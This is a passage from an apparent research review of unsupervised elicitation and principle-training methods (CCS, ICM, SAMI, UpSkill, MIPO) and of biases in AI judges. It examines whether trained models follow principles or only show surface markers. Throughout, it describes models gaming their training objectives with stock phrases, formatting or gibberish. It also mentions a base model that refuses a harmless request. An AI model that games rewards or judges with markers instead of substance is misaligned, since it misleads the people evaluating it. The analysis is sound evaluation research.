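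No real dataset would contain such a feature, so the next experiment added an opinion instead. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and stated whether she thought the review was positive, with her opinion again chosen at random. All the methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to classify the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in Alice's sentence, and may not represent anyone's opinion.

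In a subtler experiment, the prompt included examples of Alice's earlier answers but not her opinion about the text in question. In the examples, she identified topics correctly, except that she always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong topic for new texts about companies, as Alice would have, and most did well on everything else. The two standard methods usually gave the right topic. The evidence is therefore stronger for features that appear as particular words in the prompt than for features that a model has to infer.

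The experiments also raise doubts about how much the consistency condition contributes. CCS agreed with the method that finds the largest difference, which doesn't use consistency, more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Removing the most prominent feature doesn't solve the problem either. The adjustment for "Yes" and "No" already does this, but the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*.

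### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) is a more recent method that works much better than CCS. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a whole dataset, such as pairs of responses in which one is more helpful and harmless than the other. They look for the set of labels $y_i$ on examples $x_i$ with the highest mutual predictability:

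$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)$$

Each term in the total measures the probability the model assigns to one example's label when the prompt contains the other examples and their labels. The total is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can recognise and continue. ICM multiplies this total by a constant and subtracts the number of logical contradictions, such as labels that rank response A above B and also B above A. The penalty is needed because labels are also very predictable when they are all the same. Without it, the search on the helpfulness data almost always ended with every example given the same label.

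The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, keeping changes that raise the score and occasionally accepting one that lowers it. Finally, the model trains on the labels it has produced.

| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
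| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The outside labels were the correct answers for the first two tasks and crowdworkers' choices for the third. ICM also did well at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, a task that people find hard. Five annotators averaged 60%, while the model reached about 80% with either ICM labels or the correct ones.

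Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train a reward model from 5,000 unlabelled comparisons, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The first version of the paper, on Anthropic's site, reported a stronger result with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant trained without labels won 60% of comparisons against the one trained with human labels.

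These results make it hard to argue that label-free methods generally find the wrong feature. Helpfulness and truth seem to be prominent enough in pretrained models for ICM to find them in ordinary data. Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability also answers Farquhar and colleagues' criticism of CCS, because it requires more than logical consistency.

The score rules out arbitrary labels, but not labels that follow other concepts the model recognises easily. Suppose the model assigns 80% probability to each of 100 labels when they follow helpfulness, and 95% when they follow length. Mutual predictability is then −22.3 for helpfulness and −5.1 for length. Ranking the longer response higher also never produces a contradiction, so the length labels get the better score.

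Wen and colleagues tested the opposite case, a concept that isn't prominent. They made pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. The prompt only asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. "Contains the word sun" is a simple and perfectly consistent rule, but the model must also be inclined to apply it to the question in the prompt. A developer with an unusual preference therefore has to state it, for instance in a written principle.

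### Harder tests

Later work has raised doubts about how much the benchmark results show. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) came close to ICM's results with much simpler methods. On the helpfulness data, prompting with one randomly labeled example worked almost as well as prompting with several correctly labeled ones. If a model can do well on a test with random labels, a good score on it is weak evidence that a method has found the right labels.

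They also suspect that the result on misconceptions is too high. The consistency rule for that task grouped answers by whether the benchmark counted them as true, so one obvious falsehood could reveal the labels of several less obvious ones.

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on the helpfulness data, using settings they had confirmed with Wen and colleagues. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the collapse, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which a developer who needs a label-free method doesn't have.

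*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), describes tests in which another feature competes with the intended one. In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. The researchers picked one solution at random and either added a character who agreed with it, added extra punctuation, or changed the tense. The character's agreement reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. The extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and the change of tense by at most 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is the most prominent of the three features to the model, which would explain why it had the largest effect.

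Other tests used features that were already in the data. One dataset contains public statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. Every method gave answers closer to the political labels when the prompt was about political leaning, as it should, but all except one type of ensemble also did so when the prompt was about factual accuracy. When the prompt was about whether online comments were sexually explicit, all but one of the methods gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better.

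These results matter for principle training because the prompt stated what the researchers wanted, as a constitution does, and the methods still followed a more prominent feature. But the tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Canavan and colleagues also replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly labels examples with its own earlier labels in the prompt. This method had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's on ordinary data, but the two could behave differently when features compete. ICM might even do worse, since Wen and colleagues' score explicitly favours labels that are easy to predict.

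Canavan and colleagues' own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that the methods had trouble telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, even with equal numbers of each in training, partly because the length of the answer was a prominent feature. It also reports that the repeated labelling ended up marking all liberal political opinions as correct, although political opinions have no correct answer.

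### When the intended feature is prominent

The best evidence on the other side comes from a task close to following a constitution. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to label how a group, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a political party, would answer questions. They put the labelled examples in a prompt that described the group, then tested the model on new questions.

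Examples with ICM labels worked about as well as examples with the group's real majority answers. Accuracy on an international opinion survey was 71.7% with ICM labels and 71.2% with real ones. On an American survey, it was 81.9% and 81.0%. The third task was to choose the response that a certain type of user would prefer, such as one who likes direct and concise answers. The model scored 78.7% on it with ICM labels and 79.2% with real ones.

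In these cases, the group described in the prompt was evidently prominent enough to determine the labels. Because Mahbub and colleagues checked the predictions against real answers, a method that had found some other consistent pattern would have scored badly. The exceptions fit the same explanation. The ICM examples improved predictions for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, whose views are harder to infer from the label. Accuracy did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil. With the smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, ICM examples made the results worse on three of the four datasets.

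Mahbub and colleagues also compared the ICM labels with equally accurate labels in which they had placed the errors at random. The ICM labels did better on every dataset, by about eight points on the two surveys. On the international survey, the labels with random errors were no more useful than having no examples. A model evidently learns more from labels that fit together, even when some are wrong. This helps when the labels follow the intended concept, but it would also make a surface marker easier to learn if the labels followed that instead.

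### From truth to principles

Farquhar and colleagues' proof has a direct counterpart in principle training. A model that ended every response with "Banana" under one constitution and "Shed" under the other would get the best possible score on SAMI's objective. As with the probes, the feature that training finds depends on which features are already prominent. In a pretrained model's responses, these are likely to include tone, length and words from the constitution, as well as the conduct the principle requires.

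The constitution names the intended feature, although the objective doesn't. In the survey experiments, naming the feature was usually enough, but not for the factual accuracy of political statements. Whether training settles on the intended feature therefore probably depends on the principle. Conciseness stands out in any response, but the difference between being honest about uncertainty and sounding modest may be no more prominent than the difference between accuracy and political leaning was for Llama 3.1 8B.

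A marker in principle training can also be harder to notice than the features in these tests. The character who agreed with a maths solution was right only half the time, so a method that followed the character lost accuracy. But a model can rely on a stock phrase without lowering its score on the training objective.

Wen and colleagues also propose applying ICM to constitutions. The model would label which of two responses follows a constitution more closely, and a reward model would then be trained on those labels. Labels that favour the response that mentions a principle could be as easy to predict as labels that favour the response that follows it. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether the model interprets the constitution as intended.

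## Do language models trained this way learn markers or principles?

Published experiments contain evidence that models learn both markers and principles. The trained models repeat stock phrases and words from their constitutions, but they also behave differently and, in some tests, get more answers right. Nobody has measured how often a model shows the markers of a principle without following it. The evidence comes from win rates, a few printed responses, and benchmarks with known answers.

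### SAMI's win rates

Fränken and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two responses was "more aligned with the principles" in a constitution. They compared each trained model with its own base model. In the smaller experiments, they also compared the trained models with Mistral 7B Instruct, which had ordinary instruction tuning.

| Task | Trained model | Win rate over base | Win rate over Mistral 7B Instruct |
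|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, helpful queries | Mistral 7B | 66% | 54% |
| Dialogue, harmless queries | Mistral 7B | 77% | 57% |
| Summaries, weaker principle writer | Mistral 7B | 71% | 47% |
| Summaries, weaker principle writer | Mixtral 8x7B | 63% | 65% |
| Summaries, stronger principle writer | Mistral 7B | 70% | 44% |
| Summaries, stronger principle writer | Mixtral 8x7B | 62% | 68% |
| Summaries, fifteen training principles | Llama 3 70B | 60%, or 68% with reasoning | |
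| Summaries, five held-out principles | Llama 3 70B | 63%, or 67% with reasoning | |

Each figure comes from 250 queries, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points. The wins over the base models are too large to be due to chance, but the 54% against the instruct model could be. Mixtral's wins over that model are also less impressive than they look, because Mixtral is larger and was already slightly ahead before SAMI training.

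Fränken and colleagues corrected the dialogue win rates for length, because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers and the trained model's answers had grown longer. They split the comparisons by whether the trained model's response was longer, then averaged the win rates of the two groups. Suppose a trained model writes the longer response to 200 of 250 queries and wins 80% of those comparisons and 50% of the rest. Its uncorrected win rate is 74%, and its corrected win rate is 65%. There is no similar correction for stock phrases.

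Some of the wins may have little to do with the constitution. In one printed example, the base Mistral 7B summarises a post about a jealous girlfriend by repeating the same sentence until it reaches the length limit. The trained version writes an ordinary summary. Any judge would reward that improvement, but it doesn't show that the model has learned what "concise" or "comprehensive" means. Fränken and colleagues don't report how often the base model repeated itself like this.

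### What the trained models write

The paper prints five dialogue replies from the trained Mistral 7B, all written under the constitution that asks for helpful and harmless answers. Three open by thanking the user for the question, request or query. The other two, about picking a lock and about the actor Ryan Reynolds, both begin "I understand your request, but it's important to note that". None of the base model's five replies opens in either way. Two of the base model's replies start with "I'm sorry", which Fränken and colleagues had filtered out of the training data, so training may have replaced one stock refusal opening with another.

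The reply to a user who asks for Ryan Reynolds's email address is the clearest case of a marker. The base model declines in 43 words and suggests his management, his publicist or his social media accounts. The trained model also declines, but takes 118 words. It says that giving out personal information is "not within the scope of my constitution", suggests his website, social media and fan clubs, and ends with two sentences about privacy and respect. The longer answer gives the user little information that the shorter one didn't.

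Another user asks for pranks to play with a pen. The base model refuses, although the request is harmless. The trained model writes, "As per the constitution, I cannot provide specific suggestions for illegal or unethical pranks", although the user hadn't asked for any, and then lists five ideas. This is a change in conduct, and the constitution's call for alternative solutions supports it. But the list is less helpful than it looks, because the fifth idea repeats the first word for word and another is to decorate a pen holder.

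The trained model describes its pumpkin pie recipe as "detailed and insightful", but the recipe is no more detailed than the base model's. It has eight ingredients instead of nine because sweetened condensed milk replaces both the evaporated milk and the sugar. Three of the four dialogue constitutions contain the words "detailed and insightful", so the phrase can help distinguish only half of the possible pairs of constitutions. The model may have copied the phrase because it was in the prompt, with little influence from the training objective.

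The lock-picking reply differs from these cases because the model stopped giving instructions and sent the user to a locksmith, which is more than a change of wording. Some of the summaries also changed in substance. Under a constitution that favored using as few words as possible, Llama 3 70B cut a 32-word summary to 12: "Person feels confused after long-term relationship. Wants advice on how to flirt/date." The shorter version follows the principle, but it omits that the person has never been single as an adult, which explains the problem.

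Other summaries are harder to classify. Under one constitution, summaries should show empathy and use pirate jargon. The base Llama 3 70B already writes like a pirate, and its summary for the heartbroken poster includes the line "there be plenty of fish in the sea". The trained model uses more jargon and gives less advice, but it covers more of what the poster said, including the feeling that everyone is laughing at them. It also calls the poster "a lonely scallywag". A reader could reasonably judge the trained model's summary to be more or less empathetic than the base model's.

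In another example, the constitution asks for emojis "to convey the main ideas and emotions". The trained model retells the post almost sentence by sentence and adds emojis throughout. The emojis only decorate ideas that the words already convey, so a model can show signs of following even a principle about format without fully carrying it out.

These samples show that both outcomes occur, but not how often. There are only about a dozen, and Fränken and colleagues chose them as representative. They also kept the full set of dialogue responses out of their public repository because some constitutions had called for harmful content, so an outside reader can't count how often "as per the constitution" appears. The printed dialogue examples also don't include replies under the opposite constitutions. If the trained model thanks the user under those as well, the thanks is a habit it picked up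 during training and carries no information about the constitution.

### What the held-out principles can show

Fränken and colleagues used twenty summarisation principles in their experiment with Llama 3 70B and kept five out of training for testing. The table sorts all twenty by whether wording, tone, length or format alone could satisfy each principle's written definition.

| | Fifteen training principles | Five held-out principles |
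|---|---|---|
| Mostly surface | Pirate speech, emojis, Shakespearean, eloquent, scientific, poetic | None |
| Both | Concise, minimalist, humorous, empathetic | Satirical, motivational, sarcastic |
| Mostly substance | Comprehensive, coherent, independent, objective, skeptical | Philosophical, analytical |

Some of these placements are debatable. "Scientific" is in the top row because its definition includes technical language and a structured approach, but not checking claims. "Objective" requires a neutral tone and an accurate account of the post, and accuracy is the harder part. "Independent" means a reader can understand the summary without the post, which depends on what the summary includes.

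The sorting is fairly favourable to SAMI. None of the held-out principles is purely about vocabulary or format, and the model still won 63% of comparisons on them, or 67% with reasoning. The small differences from its win rates on the training principles are well within the margin of error. A model that had memorised one stock phrase for each training principle would have had no phrase to use for the held-out principle "philosophical", so the result is strong evidence against that kind of shortcut.

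It counts much less against a general habit of making a show of following whatever principle is in the prompt. A model with this habit could open one summary with "On a deeper level" and another with "This post has three components" without having trained on either principle. The habit would carry over to new principles just as well as a real improvement in following them would.

The held-out principles also resemble the training ones. Sarcasm is close to humour, satire combines humour with skepticism, and an analytical summary would look much like a scientific one. Each constitution pairs two principles or antitheses, so three quarters of the possible held-out constitutions include at least one antithesis. Some antitheses are easy to satisfy. For example, most ordinary summaries already fit "Summaries should be genuine and sincere", the antithesis of "sarcastic".

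Fränken and colleagues report a single win rate for all the held-out constitutions. A model that became much more sarcastic and no more analytical could have the same win rate as one that improved evenly. Separate win rates for each principle would be more informative, though with 250 comparisons, each rate would rest on a small sample.

In the reasoning condition, the model produced training data by first writing how it would apply the principles, starting from the words "The constitution states that", and then writing the summary. Reasoning that begins this way reveals which constitution the model was given, so if SAMI had scored it too, the summary would have added almost no information about the constitution. The prompt used in fine-tuning asks for the summary directly, so Fränken and colleagues appear to have left the reasoning out of the scored text. If so, the higher win rates with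 reasoning are encouraging, since they suggest that the model learned from summaries it had planned with the principles in mind.

### Judging with and without the principles

Govande tested SAMI on a wider range of tasks, including humanities, coding, mathematics and roleplay. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote responses to 19,663 prompts under suitable constitutions. Govande fine-tuned the base version of the same model on the responses written under desirable principles, then trained one copy with SAMI and another with DPO.

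When GPT-4 judged which response followed the principles better, the SAMI model beat the DPO model 57.5% of the time and the model with only the initial fine-tuning 58.2% of the time. When GPT-4 judged overall quality without seeing any principles, the three models did about equally well, with win rates between 49% and 51%.

Markers would produce this pattern, because a judge would notice them when looking for a principle but wouldn't care about them when looking for a good answer. A successful method could also produce it. Following "write in LaTeX" doesn't make an answer better for someone who never asked for LaTeX, and half the principles in SAMI's training are antitheses that make answers worse. Govande expected the tie, explaining that SAMI magnifies tendencies the model already has and so has little effect when nothing pushes the model either way. That explanation suggests that the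 models had no constitution in their prompts for this comparison, in which case the tie shows only that SAMI did not change the model's default behaviour.

The gains over the initial fine-tuning were largest in mathematics and roleplay and smallest in coding and STEM. The mathematics principles concerned LaTeX and step-by-step working, both easy to see in the text. Govande calls the results preliminary, and variation between categories on one benchmark is weak evidence about why a method works.

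Govande's mathematics experiment with Mistral 7B is a more direct test because the answers are either right or wrong. Both methods drew on 4,000 responses the model wrote for practice problems, but supervised fine-tuning used only the step-by-step ones. The table extends the earlier single-attempt comparison on the GSM8K word problems to 10 and 32 attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Gain from SAMI | Gain from supervised fine-tuning |
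|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 32 | 1.2% | 5.0% |

The comparison is useful because both methods had access to the step-by-step responses. These responses evidently contained something that helps with arithmetic, and simple imitation produced about three times as large a gain as SAMI on the first attempt. Applying SAMI after supervised fine-tuning added 1.3% with ten attempts and nothing with 32.

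Govande's data made it easy for SAMI to succeed without learning much arithmetic. The two responses in each training pair differed threefold in length, and their first sentences were also very different. A filter kept only pairs where the number of single-character edits needed to turn one first sentence into the other was at least half the length of the whole short response. In most pairs, the first sentence was probably enough to identify the constitution. Nobody has repeated the experiment with pairs matched for length and opening, so it is unknown how much the filter contributed to the result.

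### Training on a meaningless number

UpSkill, the method of Shah and colleagues, gives the model a number from one to five, as in "Strategy 3", instead of a meaningful principle like those used in SAMI. A mathematics problem follows the number. Training rewards responses that reveal the number and usually also rewards correct answers. This is meant to produce five different attempts at each problem, so that at least one succeeds. Since the number has no meaning, the model has to invent the differences, and the experiment shows which ones it finds when nothing in the prompt favours substantive differences.

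Shah and colleagues observed that differences between tokens "tend to reflect formatting or paraphrasing" more than distinct strategies. One Qwen model answered in Spanish under one strategy number, in Chinese under another and in programming syntax under a third. A Llama model's answers were chaotic and self-referential under "Strategy 1", and 54.6% of them were correct. Under "Strategy 3", the model began by restating the problem and got 79.2% right. Its answers under "Strategy 4" were long-winded.

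Two strategies can differ very little, as the paper's own example shows. The problem asks how much more laundry Raymond does than David. Both solutions divide 400 by 4, divide 400 by 2 and subtract, but one of them calls the unknown amounts D and R.

Some runs did much worse and collapsed. Shah and colleagues found that a common cause was the model learning a separate kind of "gibberish" for each number. This revealed the number efficiently, and the model rarely recovered from it.

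In three Llama runs, the size of the information reward had almost no relation to how many problems the model answered correctly. Two of the runs had the same reward settings and differed only in learning rate. Over the last 100 training steps, their average information rewards were 6.33 and 6.35, but the first model answered 67.3% of problems correctly and the second 1.0%. These values probably include the weight of five that both runs gave to the reward, because the mutual information with five strategies can't exceed $\ln 5$, or about 1.61 nats. Dividing by the weight gives about 1.27 nats for both, which is 79% of the maximum. The third run, with almost no information reward, got 68.7% right.

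Seneque and colleagues found a similar gap before training began. They rewrote the negative versions of their editorial principles, which made the positive and negative sets much easier to tell apart. For a model with a billion parameters, their main information-based measure of contrast rose from 2.42 to 6.44. To see whether the positive set favoured better reasoning, they also checked which set made correct worked answers easier for the model to predict. A score above 0.5 would mean that the positive principles usually helped more. The score rose from 0.07 to 0.27 after the rewriting, so the negative principles still usually helped more.

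### Where the same reward improved results

Despite these failures, UpSkill raised accuracy in several runs. The table gives the percentage of 500 GSM8K problems that each model solved in a single attempt and in at least one of five attempts. For the versions trained with a correctness reward, it shows the best result from several settings.

| Model and attempts | Starting model | Correctness reward | Both rewards | Information reward only |
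|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, one | 53.4 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five | 86.0 | 89.8 | 93.0 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one | 77.0 | 84.2 | 78.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five | 90.4 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 91.2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, one | 31.2 | 36.2 | 20.4 | 21.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, five | 70.4 | 75.6 | 60.6 | 62.0 |

The last column is the closest to principle training, because its models had no correct answers to learn from. For Qwen, a reward for revealing a meaningless number raised single-attempt accuracy by more than 8 points, so the reward must have produced more than empty markers. But the result didn't hold for the other two models, and the Qwen and Llama figures come from checkpoints that Shah and colleagues took just before training collapsed.

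Part of Qwen's gain may also come from how it presents its answers. When Nam and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, an instruction-tuned Qwen of the same size solved 93.5% of GSM8K problems, so a model of this kind can do better than 53.4%. Shah and colleagues' scoring program looks for tags around the answer and, if it finds none, takes the last word containing a digit. A model that learned to end with its answer would score higher without reasoning any better. On a separate coding benchmark, models trained with both rewards did no better overall than those trained on correctness alone.

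A much smaller experiment in the same paper suggests when the reward does change the substance of an output. A tiny network received three digits and had to write a calculation that combined two of them to give the third. Because its whole output was a digit, an operator and another digit, it couldn't switch to Spanish or add a polite opening, and could reveal the strategy number only by changing the calculation. With the information reward, the network came to favour different operators for different strategy numbers. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded rose from 79.3% to 89.7%, but the success rate of a single attempt fell from 79.3% to 39.0%.

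Shah and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, more mutual information means a better chance that one of several attempts succeeds. One assumption is that the further a strategy's responses are from the starting model's, the more its success rate must differ. Giving the same solution in Spanish violates this assumption, because the text changes completely but the success rate need not change. They justify the assumption for strategies that "differ in more than just style". The theorem therefore applies only if the model has already avoided surface markers, so it can't show that the model will avoid them.

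### Personalised answers

MIPO, which trains on pairs of responses, one written with the right user context and one with the wrong context, gives stronger evidence of improvement. Nam and colleagues compared it with personalised prompting, in which the untrained model gets the same information about the user. They used a benchmark of varied user preferences, scored by how often an AI judge rated the model's response at least as highly as a reference answer. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 39.3% with prompting and 74.6% with MIPO, while Qwen2.5 7B gained much less, rising from 70.2% to 73.8%.

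Nam and colleagues also trained the same five models with SAMI. It did about as well as MIPO in most comparisons and improved Llama 3.2 1B by 11 to 13 points on all three datasets. This replication by a different team used models that already had instruction tuning, so it shows that SAMI's gains don't depend on base models that get stuck in loops.

The printed examples again contain both markers and real adaptation. In one, the task is to explain why a colleague in a conversation decides to join another for lunch, a decision prompted by a longing for "a nice salad". One user likes answers that are thoughtful about "dietary restrictions, cultural tastes, or health-related matters". The trained Llama 3.2 3B gives four possible reasons under the headings "Dietary Preferences", "Cultural Tastes", "Health-Related Matters" and "Social Interaction". The first three headings closely copy the user's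 words. Under "Cultural Tastes", the only explanation is that the colleague might have a cultural preference for salads.

For another user, who wants attention to characters' personalities and emotions, the same model points out that the colleague usually eats alone at a desk and may want company and a break from routine. This detail comes from the conversation and helps answer the question the way the user prefers. For both users, the trained model's answer is better than the default one. The default answer for the first user gives the coffee shop as the cause.

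If training mainly taught stock phrases, a model's responses should become more alike. Nam and colleagues measured this with self-BLEU, which is higher when responses share more short sequences of words. Averaged across the three datasets, self-BLEU fell for all five models, including from 0.310 to 0.256 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, although it rose on two of the datasets for Llama 3.2 3B. This is evidence that the models didn't learn a single formula for every user. It doesn't rule out that they copied headings from each user's preferences, since that would make the responses more varied.

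An ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method, increased the number of mismatched responses per chosen response from one to ten. Scores rose for three of four models, for example from 70.6% to 78.6% for Qwen2.5 3B, and fell slightly for Llama 3.2 3B. This fits the earlier argument about the ceiling, but a response that names the user's preference is also more distinctive when there are more alternatives, so the scores can't separate the two explanations.

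### Answers that can be checked

MIPO's most persuasive results don't involve a judge. In these experiments, the chosen response answers the question in the prompt and the rejected one answers a different question. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and two sets of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Starting model | Fine-tuned on the chosen responses | MIPO | Reinforcement learning with correct answers |
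|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.7% | 35.5% | 45.3% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7% | 71.3% | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72.6% | 66.9% | 75.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 85.4% | 87.9% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.7% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 90.4% |

MIPO improved the average for every model without using any correct answers. A model can't raise these scores by mentioning the question or sounding like a mathematician. The second column shows that fine-tuning on the same chosen responses, without the contrast, lowered every average, so the models didn't just need more practice at writing this kind of response.

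Better formatting is a less likely explanation here than for UpSkill. The rejected responses in this comparison were chosen responses reshuffled among the questions, so both responses in a pair usually had the same layout, and training had no reason to favour one layout over another. It is more plausible that small models often lose track of the problem, and that training them to write responses that fit only the given question keeps them using its numbers, though Nam and colleagues didn't test this.

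The gains should be read cautiously, because most are between 0.5 and 3 points and the GSM8K test had only 200 problems. The comparison with reinforcement learning also makes MIPO look better than it should. That baseline was probably badly tuned, since a method with access to the correct answers shouldn't have reduced Qwen2.5 3B's average by 5 points. The gain of 7.5 points for Llama 3.2 1B is the most convincing, but it depended on how the rejected responses were chosen. The model's accuracy on one mathematics benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.1% with reshuffled answers, but only to 52.2% with newly written answers to random questions.

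In Govande's experiment the ranking was reversed, and imitation did better than the contrastive method. The training data may explain this. Govande's imitation data consisted only of responses that a base model gave when prompted to "think step by step", which it didn't reliably do unprompted. Nam and colleagues' models were already instruction-tuned, so they had little to learn from copying themselves.

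The mathematics result also may not transfer directly to principles. A word problem almost completely determines its answer, so a response that fits the question closely is likely to be better. A principle often has little bearing on the answer, as when a model is asked to be honest about uncertainty on an easy question. MIPO's results show that a reward based on mutual information can improve substance when the substance is specific to the prompt. Principles such as "comprehensive" may meet that condition for only some posts.

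Benchmark gains can also be less than they seem. Seneque and colleagues' combined method raised a small model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 6.92 points. This was a relative gain of 50.81%, so the score rose from about 13.6% to 20.5%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would get 25%. A score so far below chance suggests that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in many responses. Training had rewarded the model for putting its answers in the right tags, so some of the gain may come from better formatting. The same training raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from about 38% to 50%, but it combined several objectives, so this gain can't be attributed specifically to the part that resembles SAMI.

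### Larger models

The largest models in these experiments have 70 billion parameters. SAMI was tested on Llama 3 70B, and Nam and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B with MIPO. They had four newer models, including GPT-5.2, compare the trained model's responses with those of the untrained model given the same user context. The trained model won between 54% and 62% of the time. The judges came from two companies and all favored the trained model, so the effect isn't specific to one judge. However, all four judged how well the responses matched the user's stated preferences.

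Neither 70B experiment included questions with known answers. In the experiments that did, MIPO's gain shrank from 7.5 points for the weakest model to half a point for Qwen2.5 7B, which began at 91.7% and had little room to improve. A harder benchmark would be needed to tell whether the gain disappears in capable models or the test was too easy to show it.

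## Can an AI judge tell the difference?

Principle training uses AI judges in two places. They pick the winner when researchers compare a trained model with its base model, and they supply the preferences the model trains on in AI-feedback methods such as Constitutional AI. A judge that mistakes a surface marker for substance will make the trained model look better than it is in an evaluation, and will reward the model for producing the marker in training.

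### How AI feedback becomes a reward

In AI feedback, the judge reads a principle and two responses, then assigns each response a probability that it fits the principle better. These probabilities replace an annotator's choice. If the judge gives response A 80%, the reward model learns to score A about 1.4 points above B, because that gap corresponds to 80% in the formula for preference labels. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on these scores.

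This loop offers some protection that SAMI and MIPO lack, because a response that only names its principle gets no extra reward unless the judge prefers it.

The reward model learns from the judge's choices without being given the reasons for them, so it can pick up any feature that predicts those choices. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured how few biased choices this takes. The researchers first trained a reward model on preference pairs after removing every example with bold text or lists. When two responses differed only in bold text, the model scored the bold one higher 57.5% of the time. That figure rose to 88% when they added pairs in which the bold response always won, though these made up only 0.7% of the data. The same share of biased pairs for lists raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

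The reward model could probably learn about bold text only from the added pairs, so the other 99% of the data couldn't counteract them. An AI judge could have the same effect if it is right about content but consistently favours a phrase that appears in one comparison in 140. Zhang and colleagues also used their reward models to train a chat model, which then wrote more bold text and lists than before, even when the reward model had not been trained on the biased pairs.

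### What GPT-4 saw when it judged SAMI

Fränken and colleagues put the constitution in GPT-4's prompt when they asked it to choose between two responses. GPT-4 first had to compare the two step by step in at most 100 words, and it could not declare a tie. They randomized the order of the responses, which guards against a preference for the first or second position.

Every dialogue comparison used the constitution for helpful and harmless answers, which contains the phrase "detailed and insightful" twice. The trained model's pumpkin pie recipe repeats the phrase, and the base model's doesn't. A judge choosing between them has just read those words in the constitution, so the repeated phrase could decide the comparison. Fränken and colleagues did not test whether it does. They couldn't simply have hidden the constitution from the judge, because a judge needs the principles to assess whether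 a response follows them.

The length correction, which averages the win rates for longer and shorter responses, doesn't remove this problem. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge prefers the longer response 70% of the time, and the trained model writes the longer response to 200 of 250 queries. The first row of the table shows that the corrected win rate is 50%, as it should be. In the second row, the trained model also echoes its constitution in every response, which adds ten points to its win rate in both groups and so raises the corrected win rate to 60%.

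| What the judge favours | Win rate when longer (200 queries) | Win rate when shorter (50 queries) | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 70% | 30% | 62% | 50% |
| Length and echoes | 80% | 40% | 72% | 60% |
| Length, in proportion to the difference | 80% | 45% | 73% | 62.5% |

The correction leaves all ten points from the echo in place. It can also fail to remove the effect of length, as the last row shows. In that row, the trained model's longer responses are much longer than the base model's, but its shorter ones are only slightly shorter, so the differences don't cancel out. For example, its reply about Ryan Reynolds's email address is nearly three times as long as the base model's.

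Fränken and colleagues didn't correct the summarisation results for length because those constitutions asked for brevity, which the judge was therefore right to reward.

### Edits that change one feature

No published experiment on SAMI measures how much GPT-4 favours an echo, but there is good evidence on how judges react to other surface features. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of responses that differ in only one feature.

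Zhang and colleagues collected responses that contained a feature, such as bold text, and removed it to make a second version. They made 200 pairs for each of six features. An unbiased judge would pick each version half the time. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with the feature in 89.5% of pairs for bold text, 89% for an affirmative tone, 87% for links, 87% for emojis, 80.5% for exclamation marks and 76% for lists. The result for an affirmative tone may be the most relevant to SAMI, whose trained model often opened by thanking the user or saying that it understood the request.

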